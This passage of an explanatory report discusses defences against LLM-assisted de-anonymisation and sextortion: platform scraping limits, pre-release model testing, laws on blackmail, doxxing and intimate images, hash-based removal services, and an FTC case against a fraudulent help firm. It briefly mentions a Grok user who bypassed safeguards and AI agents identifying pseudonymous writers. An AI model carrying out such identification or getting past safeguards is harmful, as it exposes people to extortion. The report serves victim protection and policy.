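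Monitoring has caught data extortionists, state-linked surveillance units and people making illegal images. IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026) reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued a user it accused of bypassing its safeguards, after reports helped trigger a criminal investigation. Stolen files and illegal images are easy to recognise as signs of a crime. Someone who identified forum users to extort them might leave no such sign, which could be one reason providers have reported no such case.

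Wen and Li want developers to test models for this ability before release, as part of their safety evaluations.

### Limits on access to posts

Lermen and colleagues also suggest that platforms should limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. These measures would mostly hinder bulk matching, which needs thousands of profiles. An agent looking for one person needs only the pages a search engine returns.

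Platforms had already begun to restrict bulk data collection, mostly for commercial reasons. Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its data in 2023, and X ended free access the same year. Since 2025 Reddit has also let users hide posts from their profile page. This makes it harder to collect everything a person has written, but the posts stay visible in the forums where they appeared.

No published study has measured whether these limits make identification harder. Desai and colleagues still collected more than a thousand new Reddit comments in the autumn of 2026, so small collections are clearly possible. The limits on collection also don't apply to companies that pay. Reddit licensed its content to Google and OpenAI in 2024, which probably helps their models to recognise Reddit users. Lermen's team suggests that platforms reconsider making data available for training.

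These limits also hinder researchers, who need the same data to measure the threat. In 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, from saving most of Reddit because AI companies had been taking posts from the archive. Forums could go further and require a login to read any post, but then someone with a rare illness could no longer find the one discussion about it through a search engine.

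Sextortionists care more about a victim's contacts than about old posts. In 2024 Meta made teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default and stopped accounts it suspects of scams from seeing anyone's follower list. These changes address the right weakness, but the block on suspected scammers works only if Meta spots the account in time, and an offender can get past the privacy setting by persuading a teenager to accept a follow request. Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC continued to rise in 2025, though they might have risen faster without the changes.

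Companies also warn one another about suspicious accounts through a programme called Lantern. According to the Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025*, companies shared 5,000 AI-related signals in 2025, 17 times as many as in 2024. This shows that companies are using the programme more, but not how many offenders it stopped.

### Publishers of data

A day after Anthropic released its interviews, Li reported the matches and advised the company to take the dataset down at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again.

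As of 8 January 2026, Anthropic had kept the dataset online and changed only its description, to make clear that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. Li points out that participants may have understood the agreement differently. The script for interviews with the general workforce, a group separate from the scientists, included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

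Taking the data down would have had a limited effect once other people had copies, but it would have made the data harder for later readers to find. The risk also grows with time, because some scientists described unpublished work, and an agent can match their interviews to the papers once they appear.

Lermen and colleagues recommend that researchers test whether an agent can identify people in a dataset before releasing the dataset. Wen and Li chose not to publish their invented interviews because they contain facts about real people. They are building a service that would let other researchers run tests on the interviews under controlled access.

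### Extortion, doxxing and personal data

Extortion is a crime regardless of how the offender found the victim. In England and Wales, blackmail carries up to 14 years in prison. US federal law makes it a crime to send a message across state lines that threatens someone's reputation in order to extort money. These laws have no obvious gap that would exclude extortion carried out with an LLM.

Working out who wrote a post is usually not a crime in itself, though some countries punish doxxing. Since 2024, it has been an offence in the Netherlands to obtain or spread someone's identifying details in order to frighten them, so an extortionist there could break the law before sending any threat. The United States has no general federal offence of this kind, although federal law protects certain officials and some states have their own laws.

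EU data-protection rules apply to information about an identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means others are reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology available. In September 2025 the EU's highest court applied this test to written comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency had replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to a consulting firm. The court held that such comments can be personal data for the agency, which could link the codes to names, but not necessarily for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify the writers.

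LLM agents make that second condition harder to meet. If a recipient can identify the author of a comment for a few dollars, the comment may be personal data in the recipient's hands too. Because the legal test relies on practical obscurity, falling identification costs could extend the law to text that companies now treat as anonymous. That would affect companies that trade in such text but do little to deter extortionists.

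### Intimate images

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without consent, including fabricated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also remove known identical copies, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced the removal duty since 19 May 2026, and a platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC has warned 12 companies whose tools turn ordinary photos into fake nudes that they appear to be breaking the law because they offer victims no way to request removal.

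The removal duty gives sextortion victims limited help. It applies only after someone has published the image, but victims are most afraid before that, and the crime can unfold in one evening, well within the 48 hours allowed for removal. The duty also covers only images, so it doesn't apply to a post that reveals who is behind a pseudonymous account or describes that person's affair.

In England and Wales it is an offence to share an intimate image without consent, or to threaten to, even if the image is a fake. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a threatened image exists, so the offence could also cover bluffs. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent.

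Police have had trouble using these laws. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that police struggled to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases involving images made with Grok and that, according to victims, requests to X went unanswered. Some users were anonymous or lived abroad. Even if lawmakers add offences, police still need the platform's account records to find out who made an image.

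One victim, the Labour MP Jess Asato, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into its chatbot, Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she succeeds, victims could act against the company that made the tool without first finding the person who used it.

### Removal services

Several free services try to block an image before it spreads. They turn it into a hash, a string of characters that identifies the image without revealing it. Platforms compare the hash with the files people upload.

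Report Remove, the British service for under-18s, doesn't require children to give their names. Analysts at the IWF check each image and share a hash with internet companies if the image is illegal. In 2025 they confirmed 2,963 images and 509 videos as illegal. Adults can use StopNCII, which works on a similar principle and covers more than two million images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*.

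NCMEC's service for people whose images date from before they turned 18 is also called Take It Down, but it predates the Take It Down Act. Users select an image on their own device, and the service shares only its hash (NCMEC, 2026). Because the service is anonymous, NCMEC can't tell users whether a platform has found their image.

The hash protects people only on platforms that take part, and only where those platforms can read the files. Courthouse News reported at the launch in 2023 that five platforms had joined and that the service wouldn't catch an image sent over an encrypted app such as WhatsApp. More companies have joined since, but an offender can still send the picture directly to a victim's mother. An offender who fabricates images can also make a new one that doesn't match the hash of the first.

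### Whether to pay

The National Crime Agency's *Financially Motivated Sexual Extortion (Sextortion)* advises British victims not to pay, to stop all contact, to block the offender and to keep the messages as evidence. It advises anyone who has already paid not to pay again, because the offender will probably ask for more. Police Scotland warns that offenders may share the images even if the victim pays.

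The Revenge Porn Helpline's *What to do if you've been affected by sextortion or webcam blackmail* adds that, in its experience, offenders soon lose interest and move on. That fits a crime in which one person targets many victims and gains little from carrying out a threat. But this is one helpline's experience, and no controlled study has compared victims who paid with those who didn't. No one knows whether the advice would work as well against an extortionist who had identified a particular person and could expose them with almost no effort.

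Frightened victims also pay companies that offer to help. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, an Ohio company, at the request of the FTC (2026). The agency alleges the company took at least $60 million from sextortion victims between February 2023 and July 2026 for help that it often didn't provide. That averages about $17 million a year, equal to nearly 40% of the sextortion losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025.

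*FTC: Company netted at least $60 million* (Smalley, 2026) describes the complaint. The first package cost between $1,499 and $20,000, so even the lowest price was more than twice the average reported loss to a sextortionist. The company promised to stop the attack and track down the offender. According to the FTC, it usually just changed the victim's account settings to block the offender, which victims can do for free. It allegedly invented chat transcripts and presented stored coordinates, mostly in Nigeria and the Philippines, as the offender's location. Its staff told customers that ignoring and blocking the offender, as the FBI advises, was "the last thing you want to do".

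The company's sales staff allegedly adapted a script to each customer's fears, warning members of the military about a dishonourable discharge and married people about what their in-laws would see. This took no AI and only one fact about each person. Arntz (2026) notes in *Sextortion "help" firm took $60 million from victims, FTC alleges* that the court has not yet ruled on the allegations.
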